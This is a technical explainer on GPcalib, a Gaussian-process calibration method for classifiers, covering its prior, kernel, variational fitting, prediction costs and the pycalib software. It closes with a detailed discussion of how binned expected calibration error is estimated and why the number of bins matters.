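GPflow, the software library underlying GPcalib, gives latent functions a mean of zero by default. Zero would be a poor prior mean for this map because it would amount to assuming that the classifier has learned nothing. If g is 0 at every score, each class gets probability 1/K, whatever the classifier's output.

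GPcalib uses μ(z) = z when the inputs are logits and μ(p) = ln p when they are probabilities. If g equals the first mean, the map is the ordinary softmax. If g equals the second, then

exp(ln pₖ) / (exp(ln p₁) + … + exp(ln p_K)) = pₖ,

because the probabilities already sum to 1. In both cases the classifier's own probabilities come out unchanged. The prior thus encodes the assumption that the classifier is already calibrated, and the Gaussian process only has to model deviations from it.

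This assumption is often false, but it seems a reasonable neutral choice, since some networks are overconfident and others, such as the newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested, are underconfident. A user who knows more can choose another mean, and pycalib, the software package that implements GPcalib, provides a logarithm and multiplication by a constant as options. With logits as inputs, a user who expects a temperature of about 2 to be right would set the multiplier to 0.5.

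The earlier paper *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (Song, Kull and Flach, 2018) used a Gaussian process to calibrate regression models, which predict a distribution over a number rather than over classes. The method converts each forecast into yes-or-no questions. For a temperature forecast, one question might be whether the temperature will be at most 20 degrees, and the regression model might give this a probability of 0.3. A Gaussian-process classifier takes the threshold and the predicted probability as inputs and learns how often the answer is yes. Repeating this at many thresholds gives a corrected distribution.

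The prior mean in this method is zero, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Where a combination of threshold and probability has few calibration examples, the corrected value therefore moves towards 0.5, even if the regression model's prediction of 0.02 was well founded. In the same situation, GPcalib's prior moves the corrected value towards the classifier's own probability.

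Song and colleagues tested their method on five data sets, which they limited to at most about 2,000 examples because Gaussian-process classification is slow. It achieved the highest likelihood on most of them. But with eight thresholds, calibration mostly made the forecasts worse. They also capped the calibration data at 5,000 points and suspected that the cap explained some losses at 64 thresholds.

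### The kernel

GPcalib's kernel is the sum of two parts:

k(z, z′) = σ² exp(−(z − z′)² / (2l²)) + σ²_noise · [z = z′]

The bracket equals 1 if the two scores are identical and 0 otherwise. The first part is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Its parameter σ determines how far g typically deviates from the prior mean, and the length-scale l is roughly the distance over which that deviation can change substantially. The second part is white noise, which adds a small independent variation at each distinct score.

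For networks that output logits, Wenger and colleagues started the fit from σ = 1, l = 10 and σ_noise = 0.01. With these values, the RBF part gives a correlation of 0.98 between deviations two logits apart, 0.61 at ten logits and 0.01 at thirty, so the curve can bend only gradually.

The starting values also make the prior favour the classifier's own probabilities fairly strongly. If the logits of two classes differ by 2, the softmax gives odds of 7.4 to 1. Under the prior, the difference between their values of g has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the range within two standard deviations of the mean corresponds to corrected odds between about 5 to 1 and 11 to 1. The slope of the RBF part of g at any point has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ/l, or 0.1. A network that needs a temperature of 2 requires a slope of 0.5, which is five standard deviations below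 the mean.

Enough labels can still outweigh the prior and produce such a correction. The fit also adjusts σ, l and the noise to the calibration data. A larger σ or a shorter l makes large deviations more probable under the prior, so the fit can weaken the initial assumption that the classifier's probabilities are right when the labels contradict it.

The fitted curves that Wenger and colleagues plot are consistent with this. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the curve for AdaBoost, a badly miscalibrated boosting model, moved far from the logarithm, while the curve for a one-layer neural network stayed close to it. On ImageNet, the curves for VGG19 and DenseNet-201 stayed very close to the line g(z) = z, but those for SENet-154 and NASNet-A-Large, two of the most accurate networks in the comparison, were clearly non-linear.

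### Scores with few calibration examples

The kernel also determines what happens at scores that rarely occur in the calibration set. Suppose for simplicity that someone knew that g(4) = 2.8, which is 1.2 below the prior mean of 4. With the starting values, and leaving out the tiny noise term, the standard formula for a Gaussian process gives the following deviations at other logits:

| Logit | Expected deviation from the prior mean | Standard deviation |
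|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 14 | −0.73 | 0.80 |
| 24 | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| 34 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the known value, g returns to the prior mean, and its uncertainty grows to the full prior standard deviation σ. Calibration labels give much less precise information than an exact value of g, but the pattern is the same. In the ImageNet plots, the band around g is wider at logits with few calibration examples. The documentation for pycalib's *GPCalibration* shows that it can return the variance of g along with its value for any score, so a user can see where little data supports the map.

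Where calibration data are scarce or absent, isotonic regression extends the value of its last block, which can be 1 after just two positive examples. Temperature scaling applies the same T to every score, including those far outside the range of the calibration set. GPcalib's return to the prior is safer if the classifier is roughly calibrated at rare scores. If the classifier is most overconfident at those scores, GPcalib leaves that overconfidence uncorrected, and temperature scaling may do better because it applies a correction learned from common scores.

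The curve's return to the prior mean can also make some predictions slightly more confident. A slope of 1 means no correction, and a curve that lies below the prior mean has to rise more steeply than that to get back. In the example, g rises by about 31.2 between the logits 4 and 34, which are only 30 apart, so a prediction with one class at each of these logits would become slightly more confident. Its confidence is already practically 1, but with a shorter length-scale the same thing could happen over a narrower and more relevant range.

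### What one shared function cannot correct

Wenger and colleagues do not derive the limits of a shared g, but several follow directly from the formula.

Classes with equal scores get equal probabilities, because g has only one value for each score. Suppose the road camera's classifier gives 0.45 to both "cyclist" and "pedestrian", but pedestrians are twice as common among such images. GPcalib still gives both classes the same probability, regardless of its prior or the number of calibration images. More generally, swapping the scores of two classes only swaps their corrected probabilities, so the map cannot correct a bias towards a particular class.

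This limit applies to the errors that cancel in top-label calibration. If a classifier is underconfident when it gives 0.6 to "car" and equally overconfident when it gives 0.6 to "pedestrian", and the remaining scores have the same values in both cases, a shared g must assign the same confidence to both, so it cannot correct one error without making the other worse. Temperature scaling has the same weakness, but matrix scaling avoids it because it includes a separate constant for each class.

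The odds between two classes also depend only on their own scores. If a network confuses cyclists with pedestrians mainly when the score for "car" is high as well, g cannot use the "car" score to correct the odds between cyclist and pedestrian.

With two classes and probabilities as inputs, the restriction becomes a symmetry. Write p for the probability of the positive class and v(p) for its corrected value. Then

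v(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(g(1 − p) − g(p))).

Replacing p with 1 − p reverses the sign of the exponent, and so

v(p) + v(1 − p) = 1.

GPcalib's map satisfies v(1 − p) = 1 − v(p), so v(0.5) must be 0.5. GPcalib therefore cannot correct a forecast of 0.5, even if only 30% of those cases are positive. At other values, the correction at p determines the correction at 1 − p. Suppose 75% of the cases with p = 0.9 are positive, and 10% of the cases with p = 0.1. The second group needs no correction, but setting v(0.9) to 0.75 would force v(0.1) up to 0.25. If the groups are the same size, the best fit to the labels alone is v(0.9) = 0.825 and v(0.1) = 0.175, which is wrong for both groups.

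The symmetry also rules out the correction needed when the scores in the two classes follow normal distributions with different variances, which would otherwise be an obvious use for a flexible map. The exact correction in this case adds a squared term, and usually a constant, to the log-odds. Swapping the classes reverses the sign of the log-odds but leaves a squared term or a constant unchanged. GPcalib's corrected log-odds, g(p) − g(1 − p), always reverse sign under this swap, so they can contain neither. Platt scaling, which has two parameters, can represent the constant but not the squared term.

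Using logits can loosen this restriction, but the calibration result then depends on how the logits are written. Log-odds of s can be written as the logits (s, 0) or (s/2, −s/2), and the softmax gives the same probabilities for both. In the first form, the corrected log-odds are g(s) − g(0), which can follow any curve that passes through zero at s = 0, including a squared one. In the second, they are g(s/2) − g(−s/2), so the symmetry returns.

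The same problem affects networks with more classes. Adding 2 to each of the logits 4, 2 and 0 gives 6, 4 and 2, and the softmax still returns 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose the curved g from the earlier example has g(6) = 3.2. It then maps the shifted logits to 3.2, 2.8 and 2, and the corrected probabilities are 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, compared with 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04 before the shift. A straight line would give the same corrected probabilities both times, because equal differences in z always lead to equal differences in g.

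The log loss used in training depends only on differences between a network's logits, so it doesn't directly constrain their common level. If that level indicates how reliable a prediction is, a curved g can use it to improve the correction. If the level is arbitrary, two inputs with identical probabilities but different levels get different corrections for no good reason.

Using probabilities as inputs removes the common level but makes it hard to correct very small probabilities by different amounts. Inputs of 0.001 and 0.00001 are almost the same point on the scale from 0 to 1, so a smooth kernel gives both nearly the same deviation from the prior mean, and their ratio stays close to 100 to 1 after calibration. A temperature of 2 would have reduced it to 10 to 1. Using log probabilities as logits would avoid both problems, except when the classifier gives a class a probability of exactly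 0.

### When the predicted class can change

If g is increasing, a class with a higher score also has a higher value of g, and so a higher corrected probability. The order of the classes, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same. Wenger and colleagues state this condition on g.

GPcalib does not require g to be increasing, so calibration can change the predicted class. For example, a few confident mistakes in the calibration set might lower g at high logits, so that g(4) = 2.8 but g(5) = 2.7. A prediction with logits 5, 4 and 0 then gets the corrected probabilities 0.46, 0.51 and 0.03, and the predicted class changes from the first to the second. Because all classes share g, the same reversal happens between any two classes with these logits.

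A dip of this kind can change the predicted class only if the top logits are close. If the logits were 5, 1 and 0 and g(1) were about 1, the first class would still score far higher than the others. The prior also makes decreasing curves unlikely. With the kernel's starting values, a slope would have to be ten standard deviations below the mean to be negative, although the fit can change those values. In the experiments, the effect on accuracy was usually small.

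According to the pycalib documentation, calibration with GPcalib does not change the predicted classes. This is true whenever the fitted g is increasing, but Wenger and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that. A user who needs the original predictions can keep them and take only the probabilities from GPcalib, but the reported class will then occasionally not have the highest corrected probability. A cleaner solution, which Wenger and colleagues suggest as future work, is to restrict the Gaussian process to increasing functions.

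## Fitting the map and making predictions

Fitting GPcalib means approximating the posterior distribution of g given the calibration labels. Write zₙ for the whole vector of scores of calibration example n and yₙ for its true class. The posterior is then

p(g | labels) ∝ p(g) · v(z₁)_y₁ · … · v(z_N)_y_N.

The prior is normal but the softmax factors are not, so their product is not a normal density, and its normalising integral has no closed form.

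The problem is also large, because each softmax term depends on K values of g, so N examples involve NK values. The direct calculation factorises their covariance matrix, which takes a number of operations that grows as (NK)³. With 1,000 calibration images and the ten classes of MNIST, this is about 10¹² operations, which a desktop computer can manage. With the same number of images and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it is about 10¹⁸, and storing the matrix would take eight terabytes. Every change to the kernel's parameters would require a new factorisation.

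### Inducing points

Most of the million values on ImageNet are nearly redundant, because g is a smooth function of a single number. Wenger and colleagues therefore summarise g by a vector u of its values g(w₁), …, g(w_M) at M scores w₁, …, w_M, called the inducing points. Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014) developed this approach for two-class problems in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification* and tested it on data from 5.9 million flights.

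GPcalib uses M = 10. So few points can be enough because, with the kernel's starting values, knowing g at two points 5 logits apart reduces its standard deviation halfway between them from 1 to 0.04. Ten points at this spacing cover a range of 45 logits. Inputs with many dimensions need more points. Hensman and colleagues used 200 to separate odd from even handwritten digits, with whole images as inputs.

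The inducing points need not coincide with any score in the calibration set, and the fit can move them to where they are most useful. GPcalib approximates the posterior of u by a normal distribution q(u) with mean m and covariance S. Between the inducing points, the Gaussian-process prior determines how g continues. The mean of the fitted function is

ḡ(z) = μ(z) + Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−(z − wⱼ)² / (2l²)),

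where the weights αⱼ follow from m and the kernel. In other words, it is the prior mean plus ten bell-shaped curves of equal width, one centred on each inducing point.

The fitted map has a fixed number of parameters once M is chosen, even though the method is called non-parametric. With M = 10, m and S contain 65 free numbers, and the positions of the inducing points and the kernel's parameters bring the total to 78. A user can raise M if ten bell curves are too few.

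### A lower bound to maximise

To choose m and S, GPcalib maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. As in BBQ, the marginal likelihood is the probability of the calibration labels averaged over the prior, here a prior over functions. For any q(u),

ln p(labels) ≥ Σₙ E[ln v(zₙ)_yₙ] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)],

where the expectation is over functions g drawn from the approximate posterior. The inequality follows from writing the marginal likelihood as an average under q, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides measures how far the approximation is from the true posterior. For a fixed kernel, raising the bound therefore improves the approximation, even though the true posterior remains unknown.

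The sum is the expected log-likelihood. One could estimate it by drawing many functions from the approximate posterior q, adding up the log probabilities that each function assigns to the true classes, and averaging the totals. It is high when the functions fit the labels well. Maximising it alone would concentrate q on the single best-fitting function, however irregular.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares q(u) with the prior p(u). It is zero if the two are equal, and it grows when the mean of q moves away from the prior mean or when q becomes narrower than the prior. Moving the mean costs

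½ (m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ),

where μ and Σ are now the prior mean and covariance of u.

With three inducing points at the logits 0, 5 and 10, lowering the slope of g from 1 to 0.9 can move the three values by +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The penalty for this is 0.64 with the kernel's starting values. A zigzag of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 has a penalty of about 18, even though no single deviation is larger. Neighbouring values of g are strongly correlated under the prior, so a curve that bends back and forth is very improbable.

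The penalty limits overfitting because it is in the same units as the log-likelihood, so the zigzag raises the bound only if it improves the total log-likelihood by more than about 18. Fitting pure noise with one extra adjustable number typically gains about half a unit, so a chance pattern is very unlikely to gain enough. A real irregularity can gain enough if there is sufficient data, because its gain grows with the number of examples while the penalty for a given shape stays the same. The zigzag would have to gain about 0.18 per example with 100 calibration examples, but only about 0.018 with 1,000. The penalty has a fixed weight of 1 in this bound, and *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2024) makes that weight adjustable.

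Hensman and colleagues write that one can optimise such a bound "without fear of overfitting". This is fair for m, S and the inducing points, which belong only to the approximation. But changing the kernel's parameters changes the model itself, so they can fit chance patterns, though with only three of them the risk is probably small.

### The Taylor step

The expected log-likelihood still contains an integral for every calibration example. With two classes, the integral is one-dimensional, and Hensman and colleagues approximate it with a weighted sum over a few points. With 1,000 classes, the integral runs over 1,000 values of g, and a grid in that many dimensions would have far too many points to evaluate.

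Wenger and colleagues instead replace the log of the softmax by its second-order Taylor approximation around the mean values of g. The linear term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. Write pₖ for the softmax probabilities at the mean and C for the covariance matrix of the K values of g under q. The result is

E[ln v(z)_y] ≈ ln p_y − ½ (Σₖ pₖCₖₖ − Σⱼₖ pⱼpₖCⱼₖ).

The first part is the log probability of the true class when g equals its mean. The second part lowers this value to account for uncertainty about g, and it doesn't depend on which class is true. With two classes, it simplifies to −½ p(1 − p) times the variance of the log-odds. Uncertainty therefore matters most when p is near 0.5 and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1.

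This correction favours a narrow q, but the KL penalty grows without limit as q shrinks to a point. In a simplified case, one unknown number with prior variance 1 shifts the log-odds of n two-class examples, all with p near 0.8. The best variance for q is then 1/(1 + 0.16n), so ten examples reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.62, and 100 reduce it to 0.24.

The approximation is accurate when the distribution of g is fairly narrow. If the log-odds of the true class have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula and the exact integral both give −0.140. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives −0.053, but the exact value is −0.086. Because the approximation can be too high, the quantity GPcalib maximises is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. This probably has little effect in practice, because the fit evaluates these terms only at calibration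 examples, whose labels help to narrow the distribution of g.

### Which covariances enter the fit

Wenger and colleagues make the prior covariance matrix of all NK values block-diagonal, with one K × K block per calibration example and zeros elsewhere. They justify this "by independence of the calibration data", but it is an assumption. Although the examples may be independent draws, they share one function g, so its values at nearby logits are strongly correlated even when the logits come from different images.

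The assumption does not harm the fit. The bound is a sum over examples, and each term needs only the distribution of that example's own K values, so the bound does not depend on covariances between examples. Hensman and colleagues derive the same kind of sum without assuming any independence under q.

To save time, Wenger and colleagues use a fully diagonal matrix in all their reported experiments. This also ignores the covariance between the K values within one example, which changes the result. Suppose the only uncertainty is about the overall level of g, so that every entry of C equals c. Adding a constant to g changes no probability, so the correction in the Taylor formula should be zero, and with the full matrix it is. With the diagonal matrix and two equally probable classes, the correction is −c/4. Maximising the bound then reduces q's uncertainty about the overall level, although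 the labels contain no information about it.

With the objective in this form, an optimiser adjusts m, S, the inducing points and the kernel's parameters together. Wenger and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients. The search can end in a local optimum. Hensman and colleagues found that their optimisation went better when they held the kernel's parameters fixed until q was reasonable. Wenger and colleagues do not mention doing this.

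### From the latent function to probabilities

After the fit, GPcalib calibrates a new prediction with scores z₁, …, z_K in four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of g(z₁), …, g(z_K) from q(u) and the kernel.
2. Draw Q sets of K values from the normal distribution with this mean and covariance. Wenger and colleagues used Q = 100.
3. Apply the softmax to each set, which gives Q vectors of probabilities.
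4. Average the Q vectors.

A quicker alternative skips the draws and applies the softmax once, to the mean of g. The two results differ because the softmax is nonlinear. Suppose two equally plausible functions give log-odds of 4 and 0 for a two-class prediction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74, whereas the mean log-odds of 2 give a probability of 0.88. Raising the log-odds from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10 to the probability, but lowering them from 2 to 0 removes 0.38, so spreading the log-odds equally around 2 lowers the average probability.

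For normally distributed log-odds with a mean of 2, the averages are:

| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Averaged probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (mean only) | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.78 |

A probability below 0.5 moves up towards 0.5 in the same way, and with two classes the exact average never crosses 0.5. The pull is strongest where calibration data are scarce, and it is sensible to be less confident there. But the pull does not depend on whether the classifier is overconfident in that region, so it cannot replace calibration data.

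The size of the pull depends on the covariance matrix. With the full matrix and the kernel's starting values, the log-odds between two classes whose logits differ by 2 have a standard deviation of about 0.2 far from any calibration data, and averaging leaves the probability at 0.88. A diagonal matrix makes the draws for the two classes independent, which raises the standard deviation to 1.4 and lowers the average to 0.82. Most of that reduction comes from uncertainty about the common level of g, which should have cancelled in the log-odds.

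In the 2020 experiments, the choice between the two kinds of prediction seldom mattered. On ImageNet, the ECE with the mean alone was within 0.0007 of the ECE with averaging for all 13 networks. The largest difference favoured the mean alone, which gave an ECE of 0.011 for a one-layer network on MNIST, compared with 0.024 for averaging. Using the mean alone also avoids random error from sampling. For log-odds with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 100 draws leaves a standard error of about 0.01 in the probability.

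### Running time

Wenger and colleagues list how the cost grows with the number of calibration examples N, classes K, inducing points M and draws Q:

| Method | One evaluation of the fitting objective | Calibrating one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | NK | K |
| GPcalib, diagonal covariance | NK + M³ | K(M² + Q) |
| GPcalib, full covariance | NK² + M³ | K²(M² + Q) |
| GPcalib, diagonal, mean only | NK + M³ | KM² |
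| GPcalib, full, mean only | NK² + M³ | K²M² |

The M³ term comes from the KL penalty and is only 1,000 when M = 10. On ImageNet, NK is a million and NK² is a billion, which is why the diagonal version is appealing. Each evaluation of the diagonal version takes about as much computation as one of temperature scaling.

The measured times are much further apart. Wenger and colleagues used a 12-core desktop computer with a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and averaged over the classifiers and ten random splits of the data. The calibration sets had 1,000 images and the test sets 9,000 or 10,000. The times are in seconds:

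| Task | Method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Temperature scaling | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.34 |
| Fitting | GPcalib | 2.2 | 21 | 260 |
| Calibrating the test set | Temperature scaling | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.24 |
| Calibrating the test set | GPcalib, averaging | 0.26 | 2.4 | 51 |
| Calibrating the test set | GPcalib, mean only | 0.15 | 0.34 | 3.1 |

Fitting GPcalib on ImageNet took over 700 times as long as fitting a temperature. Wenger and colleagues observed that the optimiser took longer to converge, which is plausible because it had to find 78 numbers instead of one. The mean-only option does not help, since fitting with it took 258 seconds. But fitting happens only once, and four minutes is short compared with training a large network.

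The time per prediction may matter more in a system that runs continuously. Averaging took about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet image, and using the mean alone took about 0.3. The complexity formula implies that the mean alone should be only twice as fast, since K × 200 falls to K × 100, but it was 16 times as fast. Averaging over 10,000 images with 1,000 classes requires a billion random draws and as many exponentials, which are apparently much slower than multiplications, though the formula counts them equally. Wenger and colleagues report that mean-only calibration took at most a hundredth of the classifier's own prediction time. Since the two methods had nearly identical ECE on ImageNet, the mean alone looks like the better default for large networks.

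One-vs-all BBQ fitted its ImageNet maps in 61 seconds but took 114 seconds to calibrate the test set, more than twice as long as GPcalib with averaging.

### The software

In pycalib's *Examples*, a few lines of code fit the map to a random forest's probabilities for 1,000 MNIST images and return corrected probabilities for 10,000 others. The pycalib class expects probabilities by default, so anyone calibrating a network's logits has to set an option. Another option switches to mean-only prediction. The documentation lists the default number of inducing points as 10 in the code signature, the value used in the 2020 experiments, but as 100 in the description below it.

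Installing the package today is harder. The documentation of pycalib (2019) is for version 0.1, and Wenger developed the code in Python 3.6. It builds on GPflow and accepts a session object from TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's machine-learning library. GPflow last supported TensorFlow 1 in release 1.5.1, and release 2.11.2 requires TensorFlow 2.4 or later. Code written for the old GPflow also needs changes to run on the new one, for instance in how parameters are assigned values. A user therefore probably has to recreate an old software environment or port the method.

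Wenger's pycalib can be confused with a different calibration library of the same name, which *Python Library PyCalib*, by Silva Filho and Song, describes. That library is available from the standard Python package index, while Wenger's has to be installed from its GitHub repository. Wenger's has an MIT licence, so anyone may adapt it.

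## Measuring calibration error

The definition of ECE uses a classifier's accuracy at each exact confidence c, which a test set can't give directly. Most networks give nearly every image a unique confidence, such as 0.8137, and the accuracy on a single image is either 0 or 1. Any estimate therefore has to pool predictions with similar confidences, and the result depends on how wide a range of confidences it pools.

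### The binned estimate

The usual estimate sorts the N test predictions into B bins of equal width. Write N_b for the number of predictions in bin b, conf_b for their mean confidence and acc_b for the share that are correct. Then

ECE ≈ Σ_b (N_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) gives this form, in which a bin with half of the predictions contributes half of the total weight. For 1,000 predictions in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

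| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.52 | 124 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.71 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.93 | 445 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.020 |

The estimated ECE is 0.058. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error and so discards its direction. A reliability diagram shows the direction by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) describes such diagrams as a way to detect and diagnose statistically significant miscalibration.

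Wenger and colleagues define a family of errors, ECE_p, which averages the p-th power of the gaps and takes the p-th root. The ordinary ECE has p = 1. A larger p gives more weight to large gaps, and ECE₂ is 0.062 in the example. As p approaches infinity, ECE_p approaches the largest gap, here 0.10, which is called the maximum calibration error.

### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Merging the three bins into one gives a mean confidence of 0.782 and an accuracy of 0.764, so the ECE is only 0.018. The underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels most of the overconfidence in the higher bins.

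Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel inside a fairly narrow bin. With 15 bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose half of its predictions have confidence 0.94 and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and are right 96% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.965, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error, although every prediction in it is off by 0.03. With 100 bins, the two groups would fall into different bins and their errors would no longer cancel.

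With unlimited test data, the binned estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, because the absolute value of an average gap never exceeds the average of the absolute gaps. For the same reason, splitting a bin can raise the estimate but never lower it. The same is true on a finite test set, but there the increase may come from a chance difference between the two halves.

### Sampling noise counted as error

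Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 100 predictions with a true accuracy of 0.8. The observed accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so it might be 0.84 or 0.76. Either would count as a gap of 0.04. Chance errors in different bins do not cancel, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging.

For a normally distributed error, the mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. If the accuracy is near a in every bin and the predictions spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier therefore gets an average estimate of about

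0.8 · √(a(1 − a) · B / N).

With a = 0.8 and N = 10,000, this is 0.032 for 100 bins and 0.012 for 15. Accuracy cannot be 0.8 in every bin of a calibrated classifier, but the simplification gives the right order of magnitude. Reducing the 100-bin figure to 0.01 would take about 100,000 test examples.

With 100 bins and test sets of 10,000 examples, the estimated calibration error of a perfectly calibrated classifier would be near 0.03, although the true value is 0. The estimate's standard deviation across test sets is only about 0.002, so repeating the test would not reveal this bias. The maximum calibration error is even less reliable, and would average about 0.11 for a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same number of bins.

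The noise adds most when the true error is small. If the true gap is large, chance rarely changes its sign, and positive and negative errors mostly average out. The following table continues the same arithmetic for a classifier whose confidence is wrong by the same amount in every bin:

| True gap | Average estimate, 100 bins | Average estimate, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
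| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With 100 bins, a calibration map that completely removed a true error of 0.02 would lower the estimated error only from 0.036 to 0.032. Comparing good calibration methods is therefore much harder than detecting a badly calibrated network.

Real confidences pile up in a few bins near 1, where high accuracy and the large number of predictions reduce the chance error. If 6,000 of the 10,000 predictions have confidence above 0.99 and the other 4,000 are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.99, the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier falls to about 0.020 with 100 bins and 0.008 with 15. This is still large compared with some published values, such as the ECEs between 0.025 and 0.037 that Wenger and colleagues found for 13 ImageNet networks after GPcalib. Chance error may well account for a large part of those values, and averaging over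 ten random splits, as they did, does not remove it.

The noise also gives some calibration methods an advantage. Berta and colleagues warn that binned estimates of ECE favour calibration maps that also use binning. One reason is that such a map has few distinct outputs, so its predictions occupy few bins in the evaluation. If a perfectly calibrated map returns ten different confidences, each for 1,000 examples, the formula above gives an average estimate of 0.010. A smooth map that is also perfectly calibrated but fills all 100 bins gets 0.032.

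A tester can estimate the noise in the ECE by keeping the classifier's confidences, randomly marking each prediction right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and computing the ECE of these simulated results. The average over many simulations estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would get.

For squared gaps, one can also subtract the noise. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus a(1 − a)/N_b, and one can estimate the second term from the data. Absolute gaps have no equally simple correction. The library *verified calibration* offers an estimate that its documentation describes as more accurate than the standard ECE. It also computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping (drawing many samples from the test set with replacement).

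### Why the 2020 paper used 100 bins

The work that popularised ECE used 15 equal-width bins, as did Guo and colleagues in 2017. Wenger and colleagues chose 100 bins, citing Kumar, Liang and Ma, who showed in 2019 that the binned estimate is a lower bound on the true error when data are unlimited, that more bins tighten the bound, and that too few bins lead to underestimates in practice.

Wenger and colleagues considered this a particular problem for image networks. With 15 bins, most of a network's confidences fall into one or two of them, so the estimated calibration error depends almost entirely on one or two averages. They report that using 15 bins underestimated the error for some of their combinations of data and classifier.

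The paper's supplement also mentions the opposite problem, that the variance within bins grows with the number of bins, and calls for further work on the best number for a given sample. It does not estimate how much of the reported ECE is noise. Using 100 bins protects against cancellation but makes the noise about as large as the differences between the better methods.

With 15 bins, ECE underestimates calibration error when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes sign within a bin, and the size of the underestimate depends on where this happens. Suppose the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the gap crosses zero once, changing by 0.01 for every 0.01 of confidence. Only the bin containing the crossing is affected, and the total ECE is too low by about 0.001. The underestimate can be far larger if the crossing is in the top bin and that bin holds most of the predictions.

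### How many bins the data support

Fujisawa and Futami analysed this trade-off mathematically. Write a(c) for the true accuracy at confidence c. They assume that a(c) is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L satisfies

|a(c) − a(c′)| ≤ L · |c − c′|

for all pairs of confidences. With L = 1, for example, accuracy can change by at most 0.05 between confidences of 0.80 and 0.85. Without some assumption of this kind, accuracy at one confidence would reveal nothing about accuracy at the next, and pooling neighbours would have no justification.

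Inside a bin of width 1/B, confidence varies by at most 1/B and accuracy by at most L/B, so the gap between them varies by at most (1 + L)/B. This limits what cancellation can hide. The sampling error grows roughly as √(B/n), where n is the number of examples. The sum of the two,

(1 + L)/B + constant · √(B/n),

is smallest when B is proportional to n^(1/3). Fujisawa and Futami's full bound has a further term, because it also covers an ECE computed on the very data that trained the classifier. If that term is small, the same number of bins minimises the bound, and the error of the estimate is of order (log n)/n^(1/3).

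The number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of test examples. Up to a constant factor, that means about 20 bins for 10,000 examples and 100 bins for a million. By this rule, 15 bins were closer to the right number than 100 for the test sets in the 2020 experiments.

However, the number of bins also depends heavily on the constant. With L = 1 and without the training term, the constants in Fujisawa and Futami's bound give 28 bins for 10,000 examples. Replacing their sampling term with the noise calculated above, 0.32 · √(B/n), gives about 116. Both results assume that cancellation causes as much error as the Lipschitz condition allows, but in practice it affects only the bins where the gap changes sign. The theory shows how the number of bins should grow with the data, but not which number is best for a particular test set.

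The error in estimating ECE shrinks more slowly than the error in an ordinary average. An average has an error of order 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. At the ECE estimate's rate of 1/n^(1/3), halving the error takes eight times the data, and reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times. Fujisawa and Futami point out that estimating an unknown Lipschitz curve is subject to the same limit, so placing the bins more cleverly cannot be expected to improve this rate. Assuming a smoother curve doesn't improve their rate either, because using B bins introduces an error of order 1/B.

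The result applies to top-label calibration with any number of classes, since confidence is always a single number. Full calibration is much harder to estimate. With ten classes, a vector of probabilities has nine free entries. Dividing the range of each entry into ten intervals gives 48,620 boxes in which a prediction can fall, far more than the 10,000 images in a typical test set.

Recomputing the ECE with a different number of bins is a quick way to check whether it reflects real error or noise. If the predictions are spread evenly and the estimate is pure noise, going from 15 to 100 bins multiplies the estimate by about 2.6. If the estimate hardly changes, the error is probably real and mostly in one direction.

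### A formula without weights

The supplement to the 2020 paper prints a different formula from the standard one:

ECE_p ≈ (1/B) · (Σ_b |conf_b − acc_b|^p)^(1/p)

For p = 1 this is a plain average over the bins, so a bin with three predictions counts as much as one with 3,000. In the three-bin example it gives 0.067 instead of 0.058. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues describe a variant of ECE that weights each bin by its width to estimate the area between the observed curve and perfect calibration. When all the bins have the same width, this variant equals the plain average, which is then a valid estimate of that area.

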